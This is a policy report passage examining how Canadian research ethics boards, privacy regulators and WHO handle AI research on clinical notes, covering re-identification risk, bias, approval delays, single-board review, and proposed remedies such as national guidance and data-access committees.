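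The hospital's medication test would supply most of the first four items. The fifth would be harder to supply, because summaries from one Ontario hospital may not resemble those from a hospital in Montreal. A company that relied on the test for a national submission would need to show that the model also works on notes from elsewhere.

The Calgary results illustrate the last item. Suppose 100 patients in a group of 1,000 have diabetes, and a model matches the largest Calgary model's average recall of 96% and precision of 70%. It would find 96 of the patients and wrongly flag about 41 others. A study that used its output would report about 137 cases, more than a third too many. If the false cases were concentrated among patients taking one particular drug, perhaps because their notes were longer, the study could wrongly suggest that the drug causes diabetes.

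The guidance covers evidence submitted to the agency. It does not cover which AI tools a hospital should buy, and Canada's Drug Agency's 2025 *Position Statement on the Use of AI* explicitly excludes technologies that use AI to perform their function. A hospital could still use the reporting list for its own tests, since none of the items requires it to publish a note.

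## Are ethics boards equipped to review AI research on notes?

Canadian research ethics boards (REBs) have decades of experience with consent and confidentiality, but many are new to AI. Nobody appears to have directly tested how well they review AI studies that use clinical notes. Related evidence suggests that boards vary in their expertise, what they ask of researchers, and how long they take.

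### What is new for a board to judge

In a traditional chart study, staff read medical records and copy a few facts into a form. A board mainly needs to ask who will see the charts and where the forms will go. It faces harder questions when reviewing the university team's request to train a model on 50,000 discharge summaries.

An ethics board has to judge whether someone could identify patients from text that contains no names. Island Health warns that software can match a sample of a person's speech or writing to other text on the web. Discharge summaries are in the clinician's words, so this risk mainly concerns notes that quote patients at length, such as a psychiatrist's.

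Identification methods also improve after a board has made its decision. The World Health Organization's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) describes a New Zealand researcher who obtained chest X-rays for a project approved by a university ethics committee, removed the identifiers and shared the images worldwide. A later project showed that individual X-rays could be linked, which made it possible to re-identify patients. The hosting platforms received a request to take the images down, but they had already been shared.

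A trained model may retain passages from the notes after the team deletes its files. WHO suggests that researchers tell participants when a generative model makes it impossible to erase their data, and Island Health offers similar wording for consent forms. But when a board waives consent, patients never see this warning, so the board has to weigh the risk on their behalf.

A model can also harm people who contributed no notes to it. The medication model might miss more changes for patients who speak through an interpreter, because the training set contained few of their summaries. Article 5.5A addresses harm to the people whose information the researchers use, so a board that checked only its conditions could overlook these patients. Island Health points out that deleting race or gender from the data does not solve the problem, because other details can act as substitutes. The mention of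 an interpreter in a discharge summary could be one.

Finally, the model may change after the board approves the study. WHO argues that ethics committees review AI research too early, because problems such as bias may appear only in later stages. Continuing review could catch these problems, but WHO finds that committees often neglect it because they lack resources. A board may see very little between renewals, as it did when UTOPIAN kept collecting records after its approval had lapsed.

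### What is known about Canadian boards

#### Knowledge of AI

For *Needs and Preferences of REB Members*, Xie, Stockley and colleagues (2024) surveyed Canadian board members to help develop a new training program in TCPS 2. They did so because many countries lack education designed for board members. The survey covered training in general, so it cannot show whether members could assess a language model.

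*Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics*, a literature review, reports that authors often described ethics boards as lacking the knowledge and tools to review AI projects. These opinions are weaker evidence than a test of boards' decisions would be. WHO reaches a similar conclusion about committees worldwide and adds that many members are volunteers with too little time, which can reduce a review to ticking boxes.

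Some Canadian boards are trying to become better equipped to review AI research. CAREB-ACCER, the national association of REBs, carried a notice that the board at Trillium Health Partners, an Ontario hospital network, was seeking members with an interest or expertise in AI. According to Riding's *Development of AI/ML REB review tools at BC Cancer*, boards across the country are changing how they review AI studies.

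#### Consistency

*Ethics review as a component of institutional approval* describes what happened when the Canadian Perinatal Network, a project to improve the quality of care, applied to 16 research ethics boards. The researchers compared the application forms item by item and used their correspondence to build a timeline for each board. All 16 forms were different, and nine boards had an application process of two or three steps. The boards mainly raised issues of privacy and consent, but minor and administrative points also caused delays.

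A single board can also be inconsistent. *Informed consent for MRI and fMRI research* analysed consent forms that Canadian boards had approved for brain-imaging studies. Plans for handling unexpected medical findings varied substantially between sites and within the same site. A few forms described MRI as having no risk.

Neither project involved AI or a waiver of consent for notes. A better test would send the same AI study to a dozen boards and compare their decisions, but no such test appears to have been done. The older evidence still gives reason to expect disagreement about AI research, since boards varied even on a familiar procedure like MRI.

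#### Time to approval

The table shows how long approval took for two national projects, the Perinatal Network and a registry of children in weight-management programs, described in *The CANadian Pediatric Weight management Registry (CANPWR)*.

| Project | Boards or sites | Time to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Perinatal Network | 16 REBs | Median of 42 days, range 4 to 443 |
| Children's registry, pilot | Sites that applied after the coordinating centre | 5 to 17 weeks |
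| Children's registry, main study | Sites from the pilot | 2 to 10 weeks |
| Children's registry, main study | Five new sites | 1.5 to 12 weeks for the initial review |

The median is a poor guide for a study that needs every site, because the study can't start until the last site is approved. In the Perinatal Network, the last approval took more than 14 months. Preparing an application can also take longer than the review. Sites in the children's registry differed by up to 40 weeks in how long they took to prepare and submit their applications, partly because one board required the documents in both English and French.

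*Strategies for working across Canadian practice-based research and learning networks (PBRLNs)* reports that separate ethics applications badly delayed data collection in Nova Scotia and Ontario, and that missed timelines ultimately affected funding decisions. The Nova Scotia team also had to reapply when doctors changed their electronic record systems. The same could easily happen to a project that draws notes from family practices.

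These figures cover projects from before language models were widely used, and they do not measure whether slower boards protected people better. Reviewing an AI study could take longer if board members need outside advice.

### One board for several sites

The Panel on Research Ethics issued guidance on 22 July 2024 on using a single-REB model for minimal-risk research in more than one jurisdiction. Under this model, one board reviews a study for several institutions, which avoids duplicate reviews. TCPS 2 defines research as minimal risk when its possible harms are no greater than those participants face in the parts of their everyday life that relate to the research.

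There is a good case that a study running an open model on 500 old summaries inside a hospital is minimal risk. The case is weaker for training a model on 50,000 identifiable summaries, because the model could reproduce a patient's diagnosis, a risk that ordinary care does not create. Boards could reasonably disagree about this, and having one board review a study for several institutions works only if the others accept its judgement.

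Provincial law also limits single review, because Ontario, Alberta and Quebec each require a board that qualifies under their own law. Guidance under a funding policy cannot change those statutes. A team that wanted identifiable summaries from Toronto, Montreal and Calgary would still need more than one board unless a single board qualified in all three provinces. A single review would help more with a study of several hospitals in one province.

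There is little evidence that the model is being used, and nobody appears to have published a count of the studies that have used it. The Panel's website listed a recorded session on streamlining multi-site review in October 2024. HDRN's *Streamlining Ethics and Institutional Approvals* (2025), a 15-minute training module for people who run clinical trials, covers when one board can serve several sites and how Can-Review, a national platform, simplifies submissions. The system is still changing, according to Clinical Trials BC's *Strengthening research ethics in BC* (2026), a position paper by leaders in the province's research community.

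The choice of board also matters more when a single review covers every site. One participant in a discussion published by Healthy Debate, *How do patients feel about research ethics review* (2025), recalled research teams talking about which board to approach first for the fastest approval. Single review gives teams more reason to do this, and the fastest board may not be the one that understands AI best.

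### How local boards have responded

Island Health's April 2024 guide is one of the more detailed local guides. For AI that counts as a medical device, it requires a plan describing the changes researchers expect after approval, how they will manage them and what the effects will be. The plan cannot cover changes to the device's medical purpose, which require a licence amendment from Health Canada.

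Before an AI system influences care, Island Health expects three stages of testing at the site where staff will use it:

1. Researchers explore the system on data under access rules, using data that reflect the diversity of the intended patients.
2. They run it silently on real patient encounters, so that its predictions do not affect decisions.
3. They conduct a clinical trial to measure its effect on patients.

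Researchers can apply for the first stage and add the others as amendments, so the board sees the project again as the risks grow. Island Health requires its own silent trial even if another board has approved the first two stages. This duplicates some work but tests the model on the hospital's own patients.

The guide also shows how quickly local guidance goes out of date. It describes the federal privacy commissioner's investigation of OpenAI as still under way, although the commissioners published their findings in 2026. Island Health asked researchers to "be patient while we learn more" about synthetic data.

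Other boards have different requirements. Carleton REB's *Preliminary Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Research* (2024) requires researchers to disclose any use of AI at any stage, including data analysis. CW REB, a board for children's and women's health in British Columbia, has a *Research Ethics Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning Application Submission Checklist* (2026) that is mainly for teams that build new algorithms or apply their results to clinical decisions. A team testing a commercial model on old discharge summaries would have to disclose this at Carleton, but the British Columbia checklist is not mainly meant for such a team.

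### What the regulators and WHO want

Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy regulators adopted a joint resolution, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research*, in Ottawa on 15 September 2026. They warn that AI systems can re-identify people by combining de-identified datasets with other information. They ask developers to know where their training data came from and to use de-identified or synthetic data wherever possible.

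In their announcement of 29 October, the FPT privacy regulators made three requests about research:

- The federal health research agencies should update national ethics policy with more detailed guidance on AI research involving people.
- REBs and the bodies that oversee them should strengthen members' education and capacity to review AI proposals.
- Researchers should assess risks to individuals and groups more carefully, and share the results of their studies.

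The resolution is not binding, and privacy commissioners have no authority over TCPS 2. But they enforce the statutes that many of these studies must comply with, so their view that boards need more help matters.

In a report announced on 21 September, WHO calls for better training and resources for ethics committees, and for members who understand the ethics of AI. It suggests that committees ask researchers for a risk assessment, an assessment of the wider effects on society, and information about the data behind the model, including any tests for bias. WHO is also concerned about speed, because an AI product can reach the market as little as 12 months after the research appears.

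WHO worries that many studies escape ethics review because they use de-identified data, which American rules on human research exclude. This is less of a problem in Canada than the quality of review, because TCPS 2 requires a board to review research on de-identified notes. WHO's concern about private companies applies more directly to Canada, since a company outside the federal funding agreement could buy de-identified notes and build a model without any ethics review.

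There is no sign that the Panel has begun to revise TCPS 2 in response, although its latest news list predates the resolution. The agencies published AI guidance in November 2024, but that guidance covers writing and reviewing grant proposals, according to Island Health's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). CAREB's (2024) slides for board members address problems such as biased training data by applying an existing TCPS 2 requirement that the depth of review match a study's risks.

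### Which remedy would help most?

**More detailed national rules** would apply to every institution that accepts federal research funding. The Panel could explain when a new version of a model needs fresh approval, or what evidence should support a claim that software has removed identifiers from notes. It could do this without a new edition of TCPS 2, since it issued the single-REB guidance separately. India's medical research council took a similar approach in 2023, issuing AI guidelines that include a checklist for ethics committees.

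One objection is that rules become outdated, as Island Health's guide did. Another is that a rule requiring researchers to report recall does little to help a volunteer board member who cannot interpret the figure. The Panel could reduce the first problem by stating what researchers must show rather than which technique they must use. Addressing the second would take training or outside advisers.

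**Specialist boards** would bring scarce expertise together. WHO suggests a national or regional board mainly for countries with little AI health research, and Canada is not one of them. Such a board makes more sense for a small hospital or territory with one AI study a year. But a national board would face the same provincial designation rules as any other REB, and might know little about the communities the notes come from. Putting all AI studies in one queue could also add delays. Specialists could instead advise local boards, which would still make the decisions.

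**Data-access committees** decide who may use a dataset and on what terms. Unlike most research ethics boards, they can cut off access when a team changes its model or breaks a condition. New Zealand's national health service has a related body that reviews proposals to use public health data for AI. Its members include people who bring Māori and consumer perspectives, and an internal laboratory that supports it can test existing tools for accuracy and bias on New Zealand data.

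WHO acknowledges that these committees may also fail to foresee harm to groups and have no widely accepted framework. They are a poor substitute for a board whose first duty is to protect patients, because they exist partly to promote data sharing. In Ontario, they could not replace an REB for research on identifiable notes, because PHIPA requires an REB to approve the research plan. If they repeated the board's questions, they would only delay approval.

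National guidance is the best first step because it could reduce differences between boards without adding another approval step. Large custodians that repeatedly release notes have the strongest case for also setting up an access committee. The ethics board would decide whether a study was acceptable and whether it needed consent, while the committee would check the security of the notes and monitor changes to the model.
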